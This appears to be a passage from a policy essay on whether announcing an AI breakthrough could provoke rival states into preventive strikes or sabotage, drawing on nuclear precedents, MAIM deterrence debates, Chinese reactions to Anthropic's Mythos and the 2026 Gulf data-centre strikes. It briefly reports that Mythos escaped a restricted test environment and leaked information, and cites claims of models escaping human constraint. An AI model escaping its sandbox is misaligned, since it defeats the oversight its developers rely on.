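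The strikes that delayed a programme came well before the threat was imminent, when the attacker had the weakest legal case. Governments that wait for better evidence face a more developed programme. This suggests that a dramatic AI announcement may come after the best moment to attack, even if it is what first alarms the rival.

The risk of attack drops sharply once a state has the bomb, but the bomb can explain only part of the drop. A country completes a bomb only if nobody has stopped it, so new nuclear powers are largely countries whose enemies had already decided against an attack or failed to carry one out. Washington had considered and rejected force against both China and North Korea before either tested a weapon, so some of the calm after their tests reflects those earlier decisions.

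### Announcements of finished weapons

Seven countries have carried out a first nuclear test since the United States did, and no rival attacked any of them in response. On its face, this is the most reassuring precedent for a company about to announce a breakthrough.

A country that expects an attack has good reason to keep quiet until its weapon works, as Syria tried to do, so announcements tend to come from countries that think they are reasonably safe. A nuclear test is also unusual because it alarms rivals and at the same time shows them that the country might now answer an attack with a nuclear weapon.

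The announcements that preceded attacks concerned capabilities that were still unfinished. Congress voted for ships that would not be ready for years, and Iran publicised enrichment close to weapons grade when it had no weapon. In each case, a rival learned that its position was about to get worse while it still had time to act. Neither attack can be attributed to the announcement alone, given the oil embargo and the long hostility between Iran and Israel, but both cases are better evidence than the seven tests of how a rival would react to news of unfinished AI work.

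### Where the comparison with AI fails

A new AI model is more like Iran's uranium enrichment than China's bomb, because it may be a step towards something much more powerful and does not automatically let its owner retaliate against an attacker. An announcement suggesting that superintelligence was a year away would alert rivals to the danger without providing any of the protection that a nuclear test gives.

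A developer in the United States or China, however, would also have the protection of its country's nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran lacked. The best historical parallels are therefore the American debate after 1949 about attacking the Soviet Union and the Soviet soundings in 1969 about attacking China. Both ended without an attack, which supports Burdette and Demelash's view, but two cases are too few to show that the risk is small.

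An intelligence explosion might also leave governments only a few months to negotiate or change their minds, whereas in these earlier cases they had years. American officials debated preventive war against the Soviet Union for about nine years before they formally rejected it, and Iran's enrichment programme was public for more than two decades before the bombing of 2025.

Nuclear rivals also benefited from waiting, which AI rivals might not. Betts opposes preventive war partly because threats often fade. Stalin died within a few years of the calls to attack him, and President Nixon's diplomacy turned Mao's China from an enemy into a tacit ally. Waiting was possible because neither side's bomb could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so a country that fell behind could recover later. If Fearon is right that AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact, waiting should work again. A government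 that believed the leader's advantage would be permanent would have much less reason to wait.

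## Would a rival government believe the announcement?

A government would fear a permanent disadvantage only if it believed the developer's claim. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, giving foreign officials a claim that was hard to judge. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that the company said the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. The model had also escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but set up a programme, Project Glasswing, to share a limited version.

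### What a rival can learn from a launch

A launch gives a rival some idea of what the developer's systems can do now and, after several launches, how fast they are improving. New versions of Mythos came out in June, September and November. From those dates, an analyst in Beijing or Moscow could expect the next early in 2027.

Anthropic also said that it had not deliberately trained the model in some of its cyber skills, which had emerged as the model's general abilities improved. This would worry a foreign government, because any company's next general-purpose model might then be useful for cyberattacks, even if the company didn't intend it.

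Finding one old flaw is impressive, but a defence ministry would also want to know how often the model fails and whether it could break into a military network whose software it had never seen. The ministry would want to know how much computing power the model uses too, since a tool that needs thousands of advanced chips for each operation is less threatening than one that can attack many targets at once.

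Launches are also advertising, and a company that sells protection against cyberattacks gains if people fear them. ChinaTalk used a cynical line about this, "collecting protection money makes money too", as the subtitle of its report on Chinese reactions. But Anthropic gave up revenue by not selling Mythos Preview widely, which is some evidence for its claims because a company with an ordinary model would be reluctant to do that. Political scientists call such an act a costly signal, though this one was fairly weak because a model that is too dangerous to sell also brings its maker publicity.

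Exaggeration by AI companies may make an attack less likely. In the worked example, the announcement raised the rival's belief in a real jump from 15% to 60%. By Bayes' rule, that requires developers with a real breakthrough to be 8.5 times as likely to make such an announcement as developers without one. If exaggeration were common enough to reduce that ratio to 1.5, the belief would rise only to 21%, and the rival would still wait.

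### Why AI power is hard to count

During the Cold War, each side could count many of the other's missiles and bombers. The nearest equivalent in AI is the benchmark, a standard test that anyone can use to compare models, but a high score does not translate directly into power. In September 2026, the Chinese commentator Zhou Li used benchmarks to argue that the American lead was shrinking. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had come fourth out of 189 in one independent ranking. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had beaten Mythos 5 on a test of finding security flaws in code.

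One test covers only a small part of what an attacker has to do, so this result does not disprove Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 led the world in cyber capabilities. A Chinese official could therefore find evidence either that China had nearly caught up or that it was dangerously far behind.

Computing power is just as hard to judge. Private companies own most of the large American clusters, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a cluster is used to train a new model and how much is used to answer customers' questions.

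Governments also disagree about how to measure progress in AI. In *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the American bank JPMorganChase says the United States is betting that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting more on getting good, cheap models into use throughout its economy and abroad. A Chinese leader who believed in that bet would be less alarmed by an American breakthrough, since the new model would not yet have changed much in factories or armies. However, the bank warned that Mythos could "widen capability asymmetries overnight" in cyber operations, where an attacker can use a model without waiting for factories to adopt it.

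The same AI model can write software for a shop and search an enemy's software for weaknesses. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) explains the rivalry between the United States and China using "dual-use distinguishability", which is how easily a technology's military uses can be told from its civilian ones. They are hard to tell apart for AI, so a rival that wants to be safe has to treat a commercial launch as a possible military advance.

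### The observability problem

These difficulties are especially serious for MAIM, which depends on each country noticing when the other is making a bid for dominance. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that neither the United States nor China can observe the other well enough. Either could miss a real bid until its rival has superintelligence, or sabotage a harmless project and start a needless conflict. In his example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

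MAIM's proponents mainly suggest watching chips, computing power and data centres. Arnold objects that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and that satellites cannot detect any of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with far less money and equipment than American companies had used for theirs. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

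Arnold also objects that a breakthrough might come too fast for intelligence services to confirm, and that they would have to watch many laboratories at once. Each country would have to tolerate the other's spies, even though those spies could also steal the technology. A country that feared sabotage might even spread false information to make its progress look slower. Arnold expects this uncertainty to produce the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, pushing both sides towards attacking first.

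This last step is less convincing than the rest, because uncertainty can also make leaders cautious, and the surprise over R1 shocked financial markets but did not lead to sabotage. Arnold's call for clear thresholds for action, which MAIM lacks, is more convincing.

An announcement could give a foreign government the clear line it is looking for. Anthropic set its threshold for dramatic acceleration for its own safety planning, and told investors it might soon meet it. If a foreign government adopted that threshold, Anthropic would already have declared, in a legal document, that it might soon cross a line that government considered dangerous.

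Such a line would be a poor basis for deterrence, because the developer decides where to draw it and when to report crossing it. If companies learned that rivals were using their safety thresholds in this way, they would have a strong reason to define the thresholds vaguely or stop publishing them. A secret state project would not announce that it had crossed the line.

### AlphaGo and American state power

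Even an announcement with no obvious military content can look threatening. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world champion, Ke Jie, the next year at a summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, reported at the time that Ke was "shocked" and that people saw the contest as a battle between man and machine.

Chinese military researchers linked AlphaGo to American state power, according to a study by Xiao (2025) that Patell and Guest cite. The researchers made this link because an American company owns DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, even though DeepMind is based in London and was demonstrating a game.

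Chinese commentators drew similar conclusions in 2026 from a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of the company's models. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* quotes one who thought the dispute "strips away the veil" of technological neutrality. On this view, governments will increasingly use state power to bring AI systems into military operations. Zhou came closer to treating the dispute as evidence that the company was independent, since he saw it as a sign of deep contradictions within the US government over who controls AI.

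Military researchers do not decide whether to go to war, and they may have their own reasons to stress a foreign threat. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, which draws on 140 Chinese articles, opens with one by Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company that makes military electronics. Wang wrote that the United States was trying to widen its lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up" by developing military AI, which would presumably have brought money to his employer.

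Wang responded to the threat by competing, and China's government did much the same. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) date the top leadership's close attention to AI to 2017, the year of the match in Wuzhen. They write that Chinese policy has since alternated between promoting AI and controlling it, depending partly on how far ahead or behind China believes it is. If an announcement made China believe it was further behind, its government would therefore probably respond first by giving its own developers more support.

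### RAND's exercises

RAND has run exercises that simulate a cabinet deciding whether to believe an AI company. In its "Day After AGI" series, participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the meeting, and the group has to recommend a response to a crisis.

Predd and colleagues report on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it claims is AGI.

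In both stages, the participants had to judge whether the technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage. They disagreed about how much time they had because they defined AGI differently. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, and this belief also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

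The participants' beliefs about what AGI would do seem to have mattered at least as much as the news. Two governments could believe the same announcement and still react very differently. But the participants were Americans discussing an American company that wanted their help. Chinese officials would have less access to the company and less reason to trust it, and the exercise cannot show how they would weigh going to war.

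RAND ran another scenario in the series, Robot Insurgency, four times, presenting participants with a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to trace. Similar uncertainty could easily arise after a launch like that of Mythos. If a rival's power grid failed a month after an American company announced the world's best hacking model, the rival's leaders might well suspect the United States, even if criminals were responsible.

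### Beijing's reaction to Mythos

Chinese officials appear to have believed that Mythos was dangerous. According to InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), Bloomberg cited unnamed sources on 4 August 2026 who said officials were worried about its cyber capabilities, saw it as a possible offensive weapon, and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasted this private anxiety with China's public enthusiasm for open, cheap AI.

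The officials were planning how to respond if Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, and were not preparing any immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers. The options Bloomberg's sources mentioned were sanctions and placing American AI companies on a restricted list. Beijing also wanted to keep relations fairly warm before President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September.

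The most senior official to name the model in public was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main intelligence service. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The first of the six major risks he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours and stir up confrontation. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's The Straits Times, likewise concluded that Beijing worried more about people using AI to tear society apart than about rogue machines.

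Chinese officials were much less willing to accept American warnings about the future. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay predicting that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. In the same essay he called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and asked for continued limits on chip sales to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Competitors can easily dismiss a warning that comes with a request to restrict them.

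However, people can distrust a company and still believe in its technology. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. This combination would be dangerous in a government, since the theory of preventive war requires a rival to believe that the developer is powerful and to doubt its promises. Liu himself chose to keep working, because other companies' models would advance even if he stopped.

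China's institutions responded similarly. By late June, security companies and elite state universities were building defensive and offensive capabilities, with autonomous AI agents and more trained specialists, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). If this effort succeeds, China will be less exposed to an American cyberattack and better able to launch its own.

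The government also considered protecting China's own models. Zafar (2026) reports in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* that officials met the technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss locking down access. Restricting access could worsen the observability problem. Arnold points out that American analysts have had an unusually good view of Chinese progress because Chinese companies publish their models, and they would lose some of that view if Beijing closed the best models to outsiders.

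### Imitation, and Washington's reaction to Kimi K3

A rival that believes an announcement can also try to copy the system. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, the White House accused China of stealing from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale". China's Foreign Ministry replied that there was no evidence for this (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*).

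The dispute grew after 16 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed world-class performance on several benchmarks. This time Washington had to decide whether to believe a rival's announcement. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

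The accusation that Kimi K3 owed much to American models also gave American officials a reason to worry less, because, if true, it made the model weaker evidence that China could overtake the United States. Their response was economic. In remarks relayed by InternetUA, President Trump worried that too many controls on American companies could suddenly leave the country in second place.

Distillation works only if the copier can obtain a model's outputs. Chinese developers could distil ordinary American models, but Anthropic allowed only vetted organisations to use Mythos. This may help explain why Mythos in particular worried Beijing. Restricting access keeps a dangerous tool away from attackers, but it also prevents a rival from checking the developer's claims or catching up cheaply.

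### Talks and the *Qiushi* essay

The two governments also kept talking. After Trump and Xi's September summit, the White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They still disagreed on wider rules, with Trump rejecting global regulation of AI and Xi calling for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

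Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing also warned that military AI shortens the time for decisions and that an algorithm's error could quickly escalate a conflict.

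Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, relays his comment but cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay does not call for slowing down.

Qing admits that the abilities of the most advanced AI agents are hard to predict with traditional assessment methods, which is close to Arnold's complaint. The essay never names Mythos or any American company. Qing criticises export controls and countries that put their own security above that of others, and recommends that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to cooperate with its rival, because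 it could suffer from an accident in either country. The same fear could also give it a second motive for sabotage if it came to think a foreign developer was about to lose control and would not stop.

### Why the events of 2026 are a weak test

No government openly attacked an AI developer over these announcements. Beijing apparently took Mythos seriously as a possible weapon, but responded by strengthening its defences, developing its own models and negotiating. This restraint is what Burdette and Demelash expect, and it is useful evidence against the idea that a frightening capability is enough to provoke an attack.

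We can infer much less from Mythos about an announcement of superintelligence. Mythos threatened computer networks, but nobody claimed it could disarm China's nuclear forces. Chinese developers also had reason to think they were catching up, and Katzke and Futerman regard a rival's hope of winning as one of the few protections against war. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If the Chinese government thinks the same way, it has not yet accepted the first premise of the argument for attacking. That could change, since Zhipu already wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

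The number of cases is also small. Even if each of the four Mythos announcements in 2026 had carried an alarming 20% chance of provoking an attack, there would still have been about a 41% chance that none did.

The public would probably not know about covert sabotage, or about plans that leaders considered and dropped. If officials in Beijing or Washington discussed attacking an AI project in 2026, records of those discussions may stay secret for decades.

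## Could an attack still stop the developer?

If a government believed the announcement, it would then have to judge whether force could undo the advance. In the worked example, lowering an attack's chance of success, e, from 0.9 to 0.4 made waiting the better choice. The real chance depends on which parts of an AI project an attack can reach and how far the work has progressed.

### Computing capacity, weights and know-how

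A developer needs computing capacity, the model weights it has already produced, and people who know how to build the next model.

Computing capacity is the easiest of these to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that advanced development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. But the biggest companies have many data centres and can move work between them. Serving a few important users also takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so a developer could lose most of its capacity and still run a finished system for those users.

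Weights are computer files, and destroying one copy leaves the others intact. Developers also save their progress during training. A developer who discovered sabotage could return to the last good version and lose only the later work, as David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Know-how is even harder to destroy, because many employees share it, some move to competitors, and some of it is published. Israel's alleged killings of scientists in Iran did not end that country's nuclear programme. Several American companies also work close to the frontier, so an attack that crippled one would leave the others.

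An attack is therefore more likely to delay a developer than to stop it permanently. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 give some evidence of how long the delay might last.

### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone damaged an AWS site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", which it keeps separate so that one can fail without affecting the others. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers.

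Fortune (2026) reported that people across the region lost access to banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. The US military also used AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the strikes interrupted any of this.

Amazon's estimates of the damage grew worse over time. Within days it warned that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). At the end of April it expected recovery to take several more months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). The damage in Bahrain affected several zones, which was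 more than AWS had designed its services to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026).

The first attack may not have caused all of this damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain on 2 April, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). They made a similar claim in July, saying they had used cruise missiles, and Euronews (2026) reported that Amazon had not yet responded.

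The affected sites were still out of service more than six months after the first strikes. But AWS said most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Amazon was also replacing the damaged infrastructure. Haranas puts Amazon's planned 2026 capital spending at $220 billion, most of it for new infrastructure, so the company as a whole could absorb the loss.

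An AI developer might find it harder to move than a bank would, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of specialised chips working together, and spare capacity of that kind is scarce. A bank's payment system can run on ordinary servers in another country. Anyone judging from the Gulf strikes would therefore probably underestimate how much an attack on a developer's main training site would delay its next model. The strikes are a better guide to what would happen to a finished model, which the developer could run in many places.

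### Retaliation and data centres abroad

The Guards described the April attack as retaliation for the assassination of Iranians, and Iranian media said the site in Bahrain supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. Retaliation succeeds once it causes enough pain or expense, but to stop an AI project, an attacker would also have to prevent the developer from continuing elsewhere, which Iran did not attempt.

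A Brookings analysis of frontier AI data centres built abroad similarly warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to impose costs on a rival. An adversary could have this motive even with no interest in who builds superintelligence first.

In April 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). They said they would strike if the United States carried out threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. The threat was a response to the war, not to anything OpenAI had announced about its models.

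Building abroad could make an attack on an American developer more tempting, because the attacker would not have to strike the United States itself and might hope that Washington would respond less forcefully to damage in another country. But a developer with sites in several countries would be harder to stop by attacking any one of them, and an attack on a foreign site may be even less effective if the developer keeps its most important training work at home.

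### The dispute over sabotage

A rival might prefer sabotage to missiles, and MAIM's proponents think sabotage would be relatively easy. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have remarkably lax security, and that fixing it would take time and money the companies would rather spend on staying ahead.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are more doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They contrast sabotage with nuclear retaliation, which is almost certain to do terrible damage. A cyberattack might fail or do only partial damage, and the developer could rebuild a data centre or train its models elsewhere. If developers learned to spread training across many sites, an attack on any one site might not stop it.

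Abecassis writes that even the Stuxnet worm, a successful operation, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer's hardware is spread over many sites and varies in design, so he expects the developer to notice an attack and contain it before it affects most of the equipment.

Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players represent the American and Chinese governments. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the projects continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halt AI development in an exercise. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The results also depend on what the exercises' designers assume about the technology.

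If sabotage only delays a project, it may not deter one either. A government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent security would probably accept a few months' delay. Abecassis argues that to deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten more than the project, perhaps including targets unrelated to AI. That would be much more likely to start a war.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would carry out its threats. They note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, especially if they were unsure the attack would work.

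Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without ending a project. A developer that expects it has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research. If the developer's country carries on despite repeated sabotage and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn that it is determined to dominate them, and they can then justify stronger measures. MAIM's supporters hope most of all that the threat of sabotage will persuade both sides to accept inspections and avoid the most dangerous kinds of research.

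This reply is persuasive that sabotage could make a race slower and more expensive. It doesn't show that a country would give up a project it considered essential to its survival, and the "stronger measures" that might follow are the ones most likely to lead to war.

Delaney himself thinks sabotage could succeed. In his later review of the debate, he estimated a chance of about 25% that MAIM would work roughly as its proponents describe. He reached this figure by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence at about 70%. If China did expect this, he thought there was a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. These are one researcher's judgements, and his probability of a successful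 delay is much higher than RAND's low estimate for preventive war would imply, partly because it includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage.

Delaney also mentions that the US government might not trust a model with military work if a rival had tampered with it, or just claimed to have. The developer could not restore that trust by replacing equipment. So sabotage could reduce the military value of an American lead even if it did not slow the research.

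### Comparing the delay with the lead

The value of a delay depends on how far ahead the developer is. Suppose the developer leads its rival by nine months, both normally advance at the same speed, and an attack stops the developer's work for six months. The rival would still be three months behind when work resumed. If the lead had been four months, the rival would be two months ahead.

An attack is most likely to let a rival overtake the developer when the developer's lead is small, but a small lead also gives the rival less reason to attack. A rival that was far behind would need to cause a longer delay or attack repeatedly. Repeated attacks would be harder to keep limited, and the developer would be better prepared each time.

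The rival could also use the delay to negotiate. Six months might be long enough for talks on an agreement that neither side would have considered while the project was advancing. But the attack could just as easily end any willingness to talk and lead the developer's government to give the project more money and better protection.

### Announcing a plan, a training run or a finished system

These difficulties mean that announcements differ in how much they leave an attacker to gain.

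| What the developer announces | What force might still prevent | Why a rival might wait |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for a much more capable system | The whole project, if the attacker can hold up construction or supplies for long enough | The plan may fail, and there is time to compete or negotiate |
| A system in training | The system's completion | The result is uncertain, and the developer can restart from saved work |
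| A finished system | Widespread use, and work on the next system | The developer probably has several copies of the weights |

A rival that learns of a plan has the most time to act, but also the weakest grounds for war. Companies and governments often announce projects that arrive late or disappoint. A rival that attacked at this stage would accept all the risks of war to stop something that might never work, when it still had many peaceful alternatives, such as building its own data centres.

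An attacker usually has the most to gain while the system is still in training. The developer has made a large part of the investment and may have early evidence that the system works, but it cannot yet use the full capability. It also depends heavily on its computing capacity at this stage. A rival that believed the completed system would threaten its survival would see this as its best opportunity to attack.

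Once the system is finished, an attack can no longer prevent its development. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor before it began operating, and Iraq would have had to build another to replace it. An AI developer with copies of its weights could resume work as soon as it found enough chips. An attack might still limit how many people or military units could use the system, which could matter if a war were about to begin. But it would also give the developer's government a strong reason to use the system against the attacker.

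Most companies announce models after training them, so a typical launch falls in the last row of the table. This makes it less provocative than an announcement during training, at least for that model. By contrast, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon cross its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which gave rivals notice of something that had not yet happened.

### When the first system will soon build a better one

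A finished system can still be an early stage of a larger project. If it can do AI research, a rival would learn from the announcement that an intelligence explosion might be about to begin. An attack might still prevent later systems, even though it could not undo the first.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the clearest case for sabotage. They would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, not research that AI only assists. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic concerned AI-assisted research. A fully autonomous project would also need a lot of computing power throughout, so damage to data centres could slow it even if the weights survived.

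Writers disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis notes that some people think automated research could lead to superintelligence too fast for a rival to recognise it and respond. He thinks that even if it took months, a rival that waited until automated research had begun would have almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time.

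Delaney explains why AI progress at an intermediate speed may be the most dangerous. If progress is very fast, China may not notice until it is too late to act. If progress is slow, the United States may never get a decisive lead, and China has less to fear. If progress takes months to a few years, China could both see the threat and respond to it.

Faster research makes an attack look more valuable, but it also shortens the benefit. In the example with the nine-month lead, suppose the developer's AI lets it work four times as fast as the rival. Without an attack, its lead after six months would equal 27 months of the rival's work. An attack that stopped the developer for those six months would cut the lead to three months. Once the developer resumed work at four times the rival's speed, it would need only two months to restore the nine-month lead.

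The attack would change the outcome only if the rival automated its own research during the pause, the two sides reached an agreement, or the damage permanently slowed the developer. Leaders who thought they were about to lose everything might still attack. They would also have a reason to attack again as soon as the developer recovered, so what they intended as a single limited strike could become a long campaign.

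### Taiwan's chip factories

American and Chinese developers are both vulnerable because they depend on Taiwan's chip factories. Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. No developer could easily escape the effects, even if its buildings were untouched.

However, losing the factories would not disable chips developers had already installed. A company with a finished system could keep running it and continue a good deal of its research. The shortage would mainly make it harder to build larger data centres and replace old equipment. Cutting off the chip supply would therefore be more effective against an announced plan than against a working system, and it would be a poor way to stop an intelligence explosion only weeks away.

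Halting chip production in Taiwan might leave China further behind at first. Delaney points out that China has a smaller stock of computing power, and if neither side could get new chips, the United States would keep its advantage. Over several years, the balance could shift towards whichever country rebuilt its supply faster. A Chinese government that hoped to govern Taiwan would also have reason to keep the factories working.

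Sabotage appeals mainly because it might keep the conflict small, and attacking Taiwan to slow an American developer would give up that hope. Abecassis thinks the same dependence on chips could support a different kind of deterrence. He wants rivals to set the line for a response much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because they could monitor and block these more easily than research inside a company. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI as well as the dangers.

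A war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips even if AI wasn't the reason it started. That interruption might slow the leading developers more than a deliberate attack on one company's data centres would, and it would also hurt Chinese developers that relied on the same factories.

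## Is it safer to announce or to stay silent?

A developer can do little about its dependence on Taiwan, but it can choose whether and when to announce a breakthrough. An announcement could frighten a rival into attacking. If the developer stays silent, the rival has to guess what the developer has built, and the secret may leak at a worse time than the developer would have chosen.

### How states treat secret weapons

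Armed forces have long faced a similar choice. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines when a state gains by showing a rival its "clandestine capabilities", which lose most or all of their value once the rival understands them. For example, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may stop working as soon as the rival repairs the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the rival has read about it.

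A secret capability cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Its owner could announce it, but the enemy might suspect a bluff. A demonstration would be more convincing, but could show the enemy which weakness to fix. Most earlier scholars concluded that states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long think that revealing them can benefit a state during a long peacetime rivalry, if it has other ways to do the same job and its rival would be slow to respond.

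Neither condition held for Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command systems, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains that the United States kept quiet because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The method of interception was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their procedures and codes.

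Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s this gave the United States unusually good warning of a major war. Officials kept it secret because they expected the Soviets to respond quickly if they found out. Then John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, revealed it to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines nearer home, where Soviet forces could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find the submarines, and its admirals talked about this in Congress because they believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter ones however much they knew. In the 2021 International Security podcast *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities*, Long quotes a former official who wanted to show Moscow a mountain "too high to climb".

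The Soviet Union learned from a spy, and later from public statements, that the United States could hunt its missile submarines, and it did not attack either time. Missile submarines are an important part of a country's second-strike capability, so this threat was close to what a rival might fear from AI. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, and it could respond by changing its fleet instead of attacking.

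Long is less hopeful about revealing a capability in the middle of a crisis. The enemy may back down, fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later, unless the state that revealed the capability has secured a lasting settlement by then.

### Applying the theory to AI

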